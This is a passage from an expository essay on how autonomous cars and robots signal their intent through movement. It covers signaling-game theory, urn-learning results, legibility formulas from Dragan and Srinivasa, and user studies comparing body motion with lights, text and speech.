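The pooling equilibrium depends on how drivers would interpret a reversal that never happens. In 1987, the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test for such beliefs, the intuitive criterion. *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017), a teaching handout, breaks it into two conditions. An equilibrium fails the test if some type of sender would strictly gain from a deviation that the receiver correctly attributed to it, and no other type could strictly gain from that deviation, whatever the receiver believed.

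When every car holds, a going car gets 1 and could get at most 0.9 by reversing. A waiting car gets 0, but would get 0.9 by reversing if the driver crossed. Only a waiting car could gain from reversing, so a driver who sees a car reverse can conclude that it will wait, and should cross. But if drivers would cross, waiting cars will reverse, so the pooling equilibrium fails.

The criterion cannot rule out either of the two codes. Some cars hold and some reverse under each code, so Bayes' rule already fixes the driver's belief after either action. The criterion also rests on the strong assumption that the driver knows the car's payoffs and believes that the car reversed on purpose. A real driver might instead think that the car was making room for a truck or that its software had failed.

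### What could choose between the codes

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people often coordinate on whichever option stands out, and Lewis used this idea of salience to explain how conventions start. In Lewis's example, a person finds a patch of quicksand and warns later travellers by planting a scarecrow in it up to the chest. Huttegger reports two objections from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The first is that sometimes no option stands out. The second is that Lewis explains why conventions last by assuming common knowledge, which people may need to communicate to acquire. Common knowledge means that each party knows the game, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Huttegger adds that the scarecrow works only for someone who already sees it as representing a person.

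These are good objections to salience as an explanation of the first signs, but they matter less at an intersection, where drivers already know a lot about vehicles. Most drivers would probably think a car that backs away is giving way.

That impression has a physical basis, which makes it close to what Grice called natural meaning. A car that rolls backward has to stop and cover the lost ground before it can enter the intersection. The invented game omits this delay and subtracts only 0.1 from either type's payoff for reversing. If reversing also delays a going car enough to lose it another 0.5, that car gets 0.4 under "hold means go ahead". The average for cars under that code falls to 0.7, while "reverse means go ahead" still yields 0.95. The opposite code remains an equilibrium, since 0.4 is far better than −10. Natural meaning therefore gives the parties a reason to prefer one code but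 does not guarantee that they will adopt it.

Precedent can also decide between the codes, because people who expect others to follow a custom have a reason to follow it themselves. Here it partly favours the other code, since a human driver who stays put at a four-way stop is usually letting others go first. A driver who intends to go edges forward, which the game doesn't allow. If it did, and if edging forward didn't lower a going car's payoff, waiting cars could hold, going cars could edge forward, and each would get 1. This code would beat both of the original ones, and no car would need to reverse. The original codes therefore tie partly because the game allows the car only two actions.

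### Learning a code by trial and error

*Communication and Representation* (2020) recounts how Skyrms dropped Lewis's assumptions of common knowledge and rational choice and showed that natural selection can also produce signaling. Simple learning can do the same. *Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) analyses two players who know nothing about each other and repeat whatever has worked. A fair coin flip picks one of two states, and both players win if the receiver's act matches the state.

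Balls in urns represent each player's habits. The sender has one urn per state, containing a ball for each signal, and the receiver has one urn per signal, containing a ball for each act. A player draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what it indicates and puts it back. Both players add another ball of the kind they drew after a win, and change nothing after a loss.

A chance success in the first few rounds can grow into a code. Suppose a waiting car at the intersection happens to reverse and the driver happens to cross. The chance that the next waiting car reverses rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does the chance that the driver crosses after the next reversal. A going car that reverses will now fail more often, so its urn gains "reverse" balls more slowly than "hold" balls.

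Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the share of wins approaches 100%. Each of the two codes emerges with probability 1/2, so two pairs who learned separately would end up with opposite codes half the time. Trained agents face the same problem when they meet partners they did not train with.

The guarantee may not hold when one state is more common than the other. Simulations by Argiento and colleagues suggest that the receiver may then learn to ignore the signal and always choose the act that suits the common state. Huttegger proved a matching result for the replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which a strategy spreads when it does better than the population average. Almost every starting population reaches a signaling system when the two states are equally likely, but a substantial share do not when the odds are unequal. Skyrms explains in *Evolution in Lewis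 Signaling Games* that a few receivers who start responding to signals do badly among senders who send no information, and that pooling, where signals carry no information and receivers ignore them, becomes more likely as the odds become more unequal.

With three or more states, learners can also get stuck in partial pooling, where the signals separate some states but not others. For example, a car may plan to turn left, turn right or wait, and it can creep, hold or reverse. It creeps before a turn in either direction, and when waiting it sometimes holds and sometimes reverses. A driver watching it always responds correctly when it waits but has to guess the direction of a turn. If the three plans are equally common, the driver is right two thirds of the time. The car has enough movements to signal each plan separately, but all of them already have a meaning. If it began to reverse before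 right turns, drivers would think it was waiting.

Argiento and colleagues left open whether urn learners can end up in such a state or only stay near it for a long time. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) showed in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that they can end up there. The players' expected payoff rises on average and converges, but with positive probability they settle on a code with both synonyms, where two signals stand for one state, and bottlenecks, where one signal stands for two. One example in the paper achieves 80% of the best possible score. Huttegger found that under the replicator dynamics, such states are vulnerable to neutral drift, random changes that don't lower the payoff at the time but eventually allow a better code to develop.

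Whether the players reach a perfect code also depends on the learning rule. Shearer's *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (2025) proves that a different urn rule always produces one when there are as many signals as states, however likely each state is. Under this rule, the sender considers the signals in a fixed order and accepts or rejects each one. Once the sender reliably uses a signal for one state, it seldom accepts that signal for another, which prevents pooling.

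None of these theorems covers the intersection game, where a wrong guess can lose ten times what a right one gains. But a similar argument from drift shows that if every car held and every driver waited, small changes would favour "reverse means go ahead" over "hold means go ahead", although the two codes have equal payoffs. A driver who started crossing in front of holding cars would average −4.5, and a going car that started reversing would get 0.9 instead of 1, so each step toward "hold means go ahead" would lower the payoff of whoever took it. A driver who became willing to cross after a reversal would lose nothing, since no car reverses. If such drivers came by chance to make up more than a tenth of all drivers, waiting cars would gain by reversing.

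### When the car would gain by misleading

So far, the sender has had no reason to mislead the receiver. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how cheap talk loses detail when interests diverge. In their standard example, the sender knows a number t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose a response equal to t, but the sender wants the response to be t + b. For example, t could be how urgently a car needs to get through, and the response could be how much room another driver leaves for it.

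If b is 0.1, the car cannot report its exact urgency, because it would exaggerate if drivers believed it. The most informative equilibrium has only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Drivers respond with the average of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A car whose urgency is 0.3 does best with a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it does equally well with either message. When b reaches 0.25, the messages convey no information.

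*Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) describes economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, in which employers want qualified workers but cannot observe who is qualified. If claiming to be qualified is free, everyone does it. Employers can rely on the signal if it is so expensive that only qualified candidates can afford it.

On the road, a car that can stop might push forward anyway to make a driver think it won't. If a successful bluff would gain the car 1, pushing forward is reliable evidence only when the drawbacks of bluffing, such as hard braking or risk, amount to at least 1. When they amount to less, there can be a hybrid equilibrium in which some cars bluff and drivers sometimes ignore cars that push forward. Economists have mostly overlooked hybrid equilibria, but in the simulations that Huttegger and colleagues review, a significant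 share of starting populations moved toward them and surprisingly few moved toward full honesty.

Adam Millard-Ball, a transport researcher then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied game theory to pedestrians and self-driving cars in 2018. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians play a version of it when they step off the kerb, and they usually hold back because a human driver might not stop. A self-driving car that always stops removes this risk. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball summarizes the argument and imagines Manhattan in gridlock while people cross wherever they like and children play basketball on residential streets. He saw some good in this. According to GlobalSpec, the model suggests that pedestrians could act "with impunity", and planners might use the change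 to build neighbourhoods around walking.

In a signaling game, cars that always yield are all of one type. Pedestrians already know what such a car will do, so they can't learn anything from how it moves, and creeping forward to hurry them along is an empty threat.

The intersection game also covers the stage before that, when most cars yield but some do not. Once more than 10/11 of cars will wait, a driver with no other information crosses in front of a holding car. A going car then has a reason to stand out, because it gets −10 if it holds. A waiting car already gets 1 by holding and could only lose by reversing. Under the intuitive criterion, the driver should therefore read an unexpected reversal as a warning. It meant the opposite when the odds were equal, so the meaning of an unfamiliar movement can depend on what most cars do.

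Millard-Ball's conclusion depends on pedestrians recognising a self-driving car and trusting it to detect them. If they cannot tell it from a car with a human driver, they still have to allow for it not stopping.

### Whether a car and its neighbours would reach an equilibrium

An optimizing car and the people around it will settle into one of these codes only if several conditions hold, the first being that the car is playing a signaling game. The Berkeley planner was not playing one, because its modelled driver already knew the car's plan, so there was no hidden type to reveal. A car could discover a code by planning only if its human model included drivers who are unsure what it will do. A car that learns by trial and error could find a code without such a model, provided that real drivers' uncertainty affected its reward.

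Someone also has to find the equilibrium, and Sadigh and Dragan both note that the full game is too hard to compute. This is a strong objection to having a car solve the game while driving, but a weaker one to gradual learning, since the urn players settle on a code without calculating anything.

Gradual learning can be very slow. In one of Shearer's tests, with five states, 99.1% of simulated pairs communicated almost perfectly after ten million rounds, far more encounters than any driver will have. The standard urn rule also cannot represent a crash, because it does not allow negative payoffs.

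Drivers also have good reason not to experiment, because a driver who pulls out to test what a movement means risks a collision, whereas a car company can make its simulated cars try odd movements millions of times. Huttegger and colleagues describe a game with two states, one more likely than the other, in which populations of senders and receivers occasionally try strategies at random. If receivers experiment too little compared with senders, an outcome with almost no communication is stable.

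Even if both sides learn, they have to learn the same code. The intersection game has two opposite codes even though both sides agree on what the driver should do, so the problem of choosing among equilibria can arise without the differences between the robot's and the person's rewards that Dragan links it to. A population may also keep several codes. In *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022), simulated agents learned whom to interact with as well as how to signal, and some formed stable groups that relied on their choice of partners instead of converging on a shared code. Drivers could not handle different codes this way because they cannot choose which cars they meet.

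Evidence from traffic supports the Berkeley group's other objection, that people don't solve games in everyday life. In *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that drivers and pedestrians did not behave as the Nash equilibrium predicts. This is evidence against using equilibrium to predict who will go first, but it is weaker evidence against conventions, which people can follow from habit. For example, a driver can know that a flashing turn signal means a turn without computing a best response.

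Adaptation also does not always end in equilibrium. Huttegger and colleagues discuss a game in which the sender always wants the same response, so no informative equilibrium exists. In a small simulated population with rare mutations, the players still communicated perfectly 57% of the time, more than the equilibrium analysis predicted, and were in any equilibrium only 19% of the time.

The conditions are easiest to meet where the same people encounter the same machines every day, such as in a warehouse or bus depot. Workers can learn how one fleet behaves at low speed, where mistakes do little harm. On a public road, a driver meets cars from many companies, any of which may change its software overnight.

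### A traffic model that does not assume equilibrium

In *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), each simulated driver has a plan for the next few seconds and an uncertain belief about where the other car will be. The driver keeps to the plan as long as the perceived risk of a collision stays below a personal threshold, and looks for a new plan only when the risk rises above it. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, or settling for what is good enough instead of looking for the best possible action.

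In the test case, two cars approach a merge point 50 metres away. Each driver plans four seconds ahead and represents the other car's future as 16 bell curves, one for each quarter of a second. When a driver sees the other car's position and speed, they use Bayes' rule to shift and narrow these curves. The driver then has a probability that the two cars will overlap at each of the 16 moments, and the perceived risk is the highest of these.

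In one run, the cars travelled at 10 and 9 metres per second and would have missed each other by 20 centimetres. A driver who cared only about speed and comfort would have kept the same speed. The modelled driver of the faster car accelerated slightly and left a headway of 6.4 metres, measured between the fronts of the two cars. This is closer to human behaviour, although people merging at low speeds on three Dutch highways left 12.6 metres or more on average. In another run, the cars were on course to collide. Both drivers braked, and then the faster one sped up and went first.

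In a signaling game, the receiver's whole task is to infer something hidden from what the sender does. Siebinga and colleagues argue that game theory does not allow for communication, which is wrong for signaling games but right for many game-theoretic traffic models, in which drivers know each other's goals and observe movement only to keep track of where the cars are. Their other criticism, that game theory relies on players being rational, is fair.

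The more important difference is where meaning comes from. In the merging model, a car's speed is informative because drivers assume that it will more or less continue. If a car slows, the other driver expects it to arrive later, perceives less risk and keeps going. The drivers need not settle on a code, and slowing could not come to mean "I am about to go". The model therefore accounts for natural meaning but leaves out convention. Its drivers slow down to carry out their own plans, not to inform anybody, so their movements are cues, although the framework would allow a designer to add movements made for the other driver's benefit. In the test case, the cars cannot reverse because the simulation does not allow negative speeds.

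The model has not yet been compared in detail with human data, and it has some odd properties. Raising one driver's lower risk threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 changed which car merged first. The modelled drivers also become more certain with every observation, even when the observations conflict. If another car alternates between braking and accelerating, a modelled driver grows more confident while repeatedly changing its prediction, whereas a real driver would probably grow less sure.

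## How people infer a robot's intent from its movement

Most drivers who saw a car roll backward at an intersection would have some idea of what it was about to do, even without a convention for what that movement means. Psychologists explain this ability as inverse planning, in which an observer looks for a goal that would make the movement sensible. Roboticists have used this idea to plan movements that people can interpret early.

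### Working backward from movement to goal

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have posted a letter and set off on her next errand. Observers reach such explanations by assuming that people pursue their goals fairly efficiently, given what they know. This reverses the process of planning, because the observer works from the actions back to the goal.

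The paper makes this precise with animated figures that move through small mazes. At each step, a figure can stay where it is or move in one of eight directions. A straight step costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2 and staying put costs 1, until the figure reaches its goal. An efficient figure therefore takes the shortest route. The modelled observer expects the figure to choose the best step most of the time but not always, so one odd step counts against a goal without ruling it out. Bayes' rule then gives

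P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings).

The surroundings matter because they determine which movements are efficient. A figure that curves around a wall appears to be heading for something behind it. Without the wall, the same curve needs another explanation.

The last term is what the observer expected before the figure moved. Baker and colleagues compared several versions of it, including one in which the figure could change its goal along the way and one in which it could have a subgoal to visit first. They also tested a simple rule of thumb based on low-level features of the motion. People watched the animations and judged the figure's goal during the movement or afterwards, or predicted what it would do next. Their answers supported the idea that people reason approximately rationally and can switch between different kinds of goal.

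The mazes leave out much of what makes a street difficult. A pedestrian in front of a car has to wonder whether the car has detected them, but every figure in the model can see the whole maze, so the observer never has to work out what a figure knows.

People infer goals even from the movement of simple shapes. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants under a year old expected such shapes to take the efficient route to a goal, and others in which adults saw intentions in the shapes even after researchers told them not to. A robot therefore doesn't need a face or a human form for people to infer goals from its movement. People can also infer goals that the robot doesn't have.

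The Berkeley researchers used nearly the same method to infer a driver's reward function from recorded driving. Here, the human infers the machine's goal.

### Formulas for predictability and legibility

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separates two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) illustrates the difference with handwriting. People write diaries in their usual, effortless hand, as anyone who knew them would expect, but they write more carefully when somebody else has to read the result.

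Let ξ be a complete movement from a start S to a goal G, and let C[ξ] be its cost in the observer's eyes, such as its length. The observer expects the cheapest movement, so

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ]).

For legibility, the observer has seen only the first part of the movement, from S to the robot's current position Q. Bayes' rule requires the probability of this beginning if the robot were heading for G. In principle, this is the share of all possible routes to G that start this way, with cheaper routes counting for more. Adding up every route is impractical, so the researchers use an approximation based on the cheapest one. If V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, then

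P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C[S to Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).

The estimated probability that a robot is heading for a goal G depends on how the most efficient route to G that includes its movement so far compares with the most efficient route it could have taken from the start. The less efficient its movement so far is as a way to reach G, the less probable G becomes.

Suppose a robot's hand starts midway between two cups, and an observer thinks that it is equally likely to be reaching for either one.

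| | Left cup | Right cup |
|---|---|---|
| Cost so far | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lowest remaining cost | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Total cost by this route | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Cost of going there directly | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Extra cost | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| exp(−extra cost) | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Observer's probability | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The hand's path so far is indirect for either cup, but less so for the left one. The observer's estimate also depends on their prior. If they had thought beforehand that the right cup was three times as likely as the left, the same movement would leave the left cup with a probability of only 0.48.

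The legibility of the whole movement is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives the true goal G*:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | movement up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) is larger near the start, for example T − t for a movement that lasts T seconds. Suppose we check the observer's belief a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, which gives weights in the ratio 3:2:1. If the observer assigns the left cup probabilities of 0.60, 0.73 and 0.95 during the detour, the detour's legibility is 0.70. For a direct reach, the probabilities might be 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, for a legibility of 0.60. The detour reveals the goal sooner, but people would expect it less, because it has a cost of 2.0 and a predictability score of 0.14, while the direct reach has a cost of 1.5 and a score of 0.22.

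To find legible movements, Dragan and Srinivasa start with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjust it to raise the legibility score. The resulting path bulges away from the other object. Animators call this exaggeration and use it to make a character's actions clear, but nobody had programmed it into the robot. As with the reversing car, engineers specified the effect they wanted and a search found the movement. This effect was more directly about communication, because the score is the observer's belief itself.

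### Limits to exaggeration

In a scene with two goals, the optimizer can keep raising the legibility score by pushing the path further outward. In the worked example, the cost so far is the same for both cups, so it cancels out and a long detour isn't penalized. If the hand had wandered around until its cost so far was 10 instead of 1, and the remaining costs were still 1.0 and 2.0, the modelled observer would still give the left cup a probability of 0.73. A real person would probably wonder whether the robot was broken, or whether it was reaching for a cup at all, but the formula divides all the probability between the listed goals.

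Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the path's cost function at a value β. They call the set of paths within this cap a trust region because they trust the formula only there. They tested seven caps on a simulated dot that moved toward one of two goals, and analysed answers from 297 people who had each seen one video. Viewers stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it was given. Scores improved as the cap rose to β = 40 and then levelled off. The cap accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, a medium to large effect.

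The researchers had expected scores to fall at the highest cap, β = 320, but they did not do so significantly. Most viewers of that video either answered almost at once or waited until the end, so the score gave little information about the middle of the video. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Their confidence, adjusted for whether they answered correctly, was higher at β = 40 than at either extreme. They were also much more likely at β = 320 than at β = 40 to think the dot was going to neither goal.

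### Efficient by whose standards?

Another experiment showed a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Each of the 432 participants, recruited online, saw only one of these characters. The researchers cropped the human's head out of the video so that viewers could not use gaze. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched a video and rated how well it matched. Others stopped the video when they knew which object the character was reaching for.

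The legible movements scored 6.75 on average and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of movement accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. One reason may be that the two HERB movements differed little even in theory, with legibility scores of 0.67 and 0.63.

On predictability, people found the direct path closer to what they had expected from the dot and the human, but not from HERB. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and each gave a different answer. One thought that its large hand would knock over the other object. Another thought that it would be more careful than a human, and a third that it would move one joint at a time. The fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth expected it to push against the other object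 for support.

Inverse planning works only if the observer has a reasonable idea of what is efficient for the machine. Most people know roughly how a car steers and how long it takes to stop, so they can make a fair guess about a car, but robot arms and legged robots are less familiar. Dragan and Srinivasa report early evidence that people can learn how a robot tends to move, but that they learn less well when its movements are less natural.

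### Clutter, viewpoint and rival measures

The examples with two cups are also easier than most real scenes. If a third cup stands between them, any exaggeration on the way to the middle cup points toward one of its neighbours. The direct path is then the most legible, but the observer may still be unsure until late in the movement. Obstacles cause a different problem. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the legible path passes closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because that separates the two goals more clearly. A car that slows before a junction can also be ambiguous, because it could be about to turn, park or let somebody cross, and slowing a little earlier would not distinguish between these.

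The observer's position also matters, because a path that is clear to one observer may be ambiguous to another. Suppose two cups stand side by side and the robot's hand swings wide to the left. Someone across the table sees the swing clearly. Someone at the end of the table, in line with the cups, sees the hand move slightly closer or further away, which is harder to judge. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes planners that compute legibility from the observer's viewpoint and account for objects that block the view. *Legibot* (2024) applies a similar idea to a robot that delivers items to one person in a group, and represents each observer by their position and the direction they face.

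There is no agreed measure of legibility. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) explains that formulations differ in what the robot is trying to communicate, how the observer makes inferences, what the observer can see, and how much efficiency the robot should give up. The 2013 legibility formula remains in use, for example in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), but other measures can rank the same movements differently.

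*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), for example, measures predictability as the average log-likelihood per step, whereas the 2013 formula uses the total cost. Suppose one path has a total cost of 2.0 over ten steps and another has a total cost of 3.0 over twenty. The first is more predictable by total cost, but if we ignore the constants that make probabilities add up to one, the second is more predictable per step, at −0.15 against −0.20. Measurements on people also disagreed in the experiment with seven caps, where extreme exaggeration was significantly harmful according to the confidence ratings but not the stopping score. A claim that one robot is more legible than another therefore needs to specify the observer, the viewpoint and the measure.

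### Movement in shared tasks

People who work with a robot have to act on what they infer about its goal, not just name the goal as viewers of a video do. In the experiment with the robot Leonardo, volunteers finished sooner when its gaze and expressions showed what it had understood. There were also fewer errors, with an average of three in that version and six in the other. In runs with more than four errors, the task took an average of 118 seconds with the expressive robot and 401 seconds with the other one. Breazeal and colleagues report no significance test for the times, and with nine recordings per group, the 401-second average must come from very few people.

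The videos also show that volunteers tended to keep pointing at a button until Leonardo looked at it, and lowered their hands when it looked back at them. Those with the unresponsive version often tried to look into its eyes to see whether it was reacting. The clearest case of unplanned communication in the experiment came in one run when the robot nodded by accident after a volunteer had taught it a button's name. The volunteer took the nod as an acknowledgement and needed longer than usual to discover that the robot had not learned the name.

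The benefit of a robot's nonverbal behaviour may depend on how difficult the task is. In *Robot nonverbal behavior improves task performance in difficult collaborations*, Admoni, Weng and colleagues (2016) made a task harder by adding steps to memorize or by interrupting people. The robot's nonverbal behaviour made little difference in the easy version, but it improved recall and reduced completion times in the harder ones. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports that predictable and legible goal-directed motion improved performance in a physical task and made the collaboration more fluent.

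In *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2025), a person and a wheeled robot each held one end of a light wooden stick and carried it past an obstacle. They had to agree without speaking on which side to pass it. The robot used both partners' movements to estimate the probability that they were passing on the left or the right, and treated this estimate as the person's belief. It then chose its movements by minimizing an objective that included the entropy of that belief. The entropy is 0.84 bits when the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, compared with 1 bit when the sides are equally likely. This robot used entropy to reduce the person's uncertainty about the shared plan, whereas the Berkeley car that inched forward used it to reduce its own uncertainty about a driver.

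Each of the 24 participants carried the stick three times with each of three controllers. A trial failed if, for example, the stick hit the obstacle or left the work area.

| Controller | Successful trials | Average time when successful | Fluency rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces the person's uncertainty | 71 of 72 | 28.5 s | 5.7 |
| Same planner without the entropy term | 64 of 72 | 28.9 s | 4.6 |
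| Follows paths learned from human demonstrations | 37 of 72 | 25.0 s | 3.7 |

Comparing the first two controllers is most informative because they differ only in the entropy term. Yang and Mavrogiannis attribute the improvement to earlier agreement on a side. The robot committed to a side sooner and took a wider path, whereas the other controllers often drove straight toward the goal and tried to pass the obstacle on the opposite side from the person. This explanation is plausible, but a wider path also leaves more room for error around the obstacle, even if the person has understood nothing. Testing a controller that keeps farther from the obstacle without modelling the person's belief would help separate the two explanations. Several participants said informally that they were unsure how to communicate with the robot or whether it noticed them. The robot moved at no more than 0.3 metres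 per second, so they had plenty of time to adjust.

### A robot that learned to yield visibly

Researchers deliberately built communication into most of these movements, so they are not evidence that an optimizer will develop signals on its own. Breazeal's team wrote Leonardo's gaze behaviour, Dragan and Srinivasa optimized for legibility, and Yang and Mavrogiannis included the person's uncertainty in the cost function. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) comes closer to such evidence, because its robot's reward function had no term for legibility or the person's beliefs.

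A small wheeled robot and a person crossed paths roughly at right angles. The robot's reward covered its own progress, the person's progress and effort, and safety, with a small penalty for sending an explicit message. Changing the weights on each one's progress made the robot tend either to yield or to go first. The robot sent explicit messages through a vibrating device that the person wore. Three short pulses meant the robot would yield, and one long vibration meant it would not.

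The model of human behavior had two parts. One predicted how a person would walk, using a reward function learned from four people's recorded movements. The other was a form of inverse planning, in which the person inferred from the robot's recent motion and messages whether it meant to yield. In the model, the person then acted on this belief, so someone who thought the robot was 80% likely to yield would go first with 80% probability.

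When yielding, the robot slowed down early because the model predicted that this would make the person more likely to believe the robot was yielding, and therefore to go first, which increased the robot's expected reward. Dragan had hoped for this kind of result in 2017.

Twelve people crossed paths with the robot under three conditions. Each condition had 20 trials, of which the first ten were for practice.

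| | Motion and vibration | Motion only | Collision avoidance without a human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in front when the robot meant to yield | 94% | 72% | 33% |
| Passed in front when the robot meant to go first | 11% | 50% | 55% |
| Trust in the robot (1 to 7) | 6.6 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

People who understood the robot would pass in front of it when it meant to yield and behind it when it meant to go first. Motion alone greatly helped people guess the robot's intent when it meant to yield. It barely helped when the robot meant to go first, and people then guessed wrong about half the time.

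The comparison with plain collision avoidance is also a rough version of the test that holds a person's reaction fixed. When the robot did not predict how people would respond, it slowed only when it was very close, so the planner chose to slow early at least partly for its effect on them. Participants could also adapt their response, because the researchers revealed the robot's true intent after each practice trial. The early slowing therefore fits the strict definition of a signal better than the reversing car does, although people had already learned from each other that slowing down can mean giving way.

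However, the engineers had built the link between slowing and yielding into the human model, which assumed that people expect a yielding robot not to head straight for them at close range and a robot with priority to keep its normal speed. The planner worked out when to slow down. The researchers had also asked the robot to make the crossing easier for the person, much as Sadigh had asked for the driver to go first. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a planner can use an existing meaning without a reward for communicating, but it does not show a planner inventing a new one.

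It also shows how some people can miss a useful movement. Bold walkers soon learned that the robot would slow for them. Timid walkers kept their distance or waited, so the robot sometimes had no reason to slow down, even when it was supposed to yield. They therefore saw it slow less often and had less chance to learn what the slowing meant.

### Motion compared with lights, text and speech

Motion is easy to misunderstand, so a simple remedy is an external display, which uses lights, text or symbols on the outside of a machine to show what it will do. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath et al., 2026) compared several ways of signaling on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Each of 210 participants watched ten short videos from a set of 78 and predicted what the robot would do next. The videos showed the robot at a crosswalk, turning, passing a pedestrian or starting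 to move. It signaled by leaning, bowing or moving its limbs, with lights, with written phrases such as "TURNING LEFT", or with a voice that spoke the same phrases.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | About 14% |
| Body motion | About 44% |
| Lights | About 58% |
| Speech | About 82% |
| Text | About 88% |

People who saw no signal did no better than chance at choosing among six possible answers. Ordinary movement may still be informative. Cohen and colleagues kept the robot's basic path the same within each scenario to compare the signals fairly, and this probably removed much of what people would normally use. The body movements came from animation principles and earlier robotics research, and nobody had optimized them for legibility. The result is therefore about designed body language and is only weak evidence about movements that an optimizer might find.

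The study also favoured text and speech because the researchers enlarged the display in the videos and used phrases like "TURNING LEFT" that nearly matched the answers people could choose. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that online videos may overstate how well explicit signals work. On a street, a pedestrian may be behind the robot, may not hear it over traffic, or may not be able to read its language. Whether displays work across countries is also an open question.

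People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7 when they saw no signal and were nearly always wrong, but only about 4.2 when body motion tripled their accuracy. Adding a matching signal to an explicit one raised confidence slightly but did not make predictions more accurate.

In some videos, the signals contradicted each other, as when the text indicated a right turn while the body turned left. Viewers were less confident than when the signals agreed, and their confidence dropped more when body motion contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals conflicted. However, it did not fall below the level for a robot that gave no signal, and trust fell only slightly. A person who sees contradictory signals should be warier than usual, but these viewers apparently were not. The ratings also don't show which signal a pedestrian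 would act on.

Che and colleagues had to make an assumption about this in their human model. An explicit message has a strong effect at first and then fades, because the robot's plans may change. If the message is the only evidence, the probability that the robot still intends what it announced is

(A·exp(−t/M) + 1) / (A·exp(−t/M) + 2),

where t is the time since the message, A sets its initial strength and M how slowly it fades. If A is 8, the probability starts at 0.9 and drifts down to 0.5. When the researchers simulated a robot that announced it would go first and then slowed down, the modelled person believed the message at first and gradually came to trust the motion instead. That is a sensible guess about how people combine the two, but the user study did not test it with false messages.

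The case for an explicit signal is strongest when movement alone doesn't make a robot's intent clear. In the crossing experiment, the vibration made the biggest difference when the robot meant to go first, cutting the share of people who stepped in front of it from 50% to 11%. Slowing down shows that a robot is yielding, but a robot that keeps going looks much the same whether it is claiming priority or has not detected anyone. In simulation, the study's planner sent a message only when it was unclear who should go first, because each message carried a penalty.

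A display is less useful when engineers rely on it instead of attending to how the robot moves. Volunteers looked for information in Leonardo's eyes even when there was none, and pedestrians who have learned to rely on a van's braking will not necessarily stop doing so because it has a lamp. If separate software controls the lamp, the lamp may signal "yielding" while the planner edges the van forward to make people wait. Engineers who add a display would therefore need to control it from the same plan as the wheels and test it with people who can see both the display and the movement.

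## How people misread robot actions

Few pedestrians know how a driverless car's software works, so most judge the car by what they know about human drivers. This often works, but it can fail in three ways. People may see a message where there is none, misinterpret an informative action, or miss a message entirely.

Whether an action is informative depends on what the observer wants to know. For a pedestrian who wonders if a car is yielding, the likelihood ratio measures how much evidence an action provides:

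L = P(action | yielding) / P(action | not yielding).

If a car takes an action equally often whether or not it is yielding, the action is no evidence either way. If the car takes the action nine times as often when it is yielding as when it is not, seeing the action multiplies the odds that the car is yielding by nine. Pedestrians don't calculate this ratio, but they behave as if they had an estimate of it. Someone who sees a message where there is none treats an action with a ratio of 1 as evidence, and someone who misses a message treats real evidence as if the ratio were 1. Someone who takes the wrong message is right that the action is informative, but misjudges how strong the evidence is or what it is evidence of.

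### The same stop from a human and a robot

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers stop 90% of the time when they are yielding and 10% of the time when they are not, perhaps to let out a passenger. If a driver is equally likely to yield or not, Bayes' rule gives

P(yielding | stop) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

A robot car stops just as often when it is yielding. But it also stops 60% of the time when it is not, because its software halts whenever it cannot classify an object. For this car,

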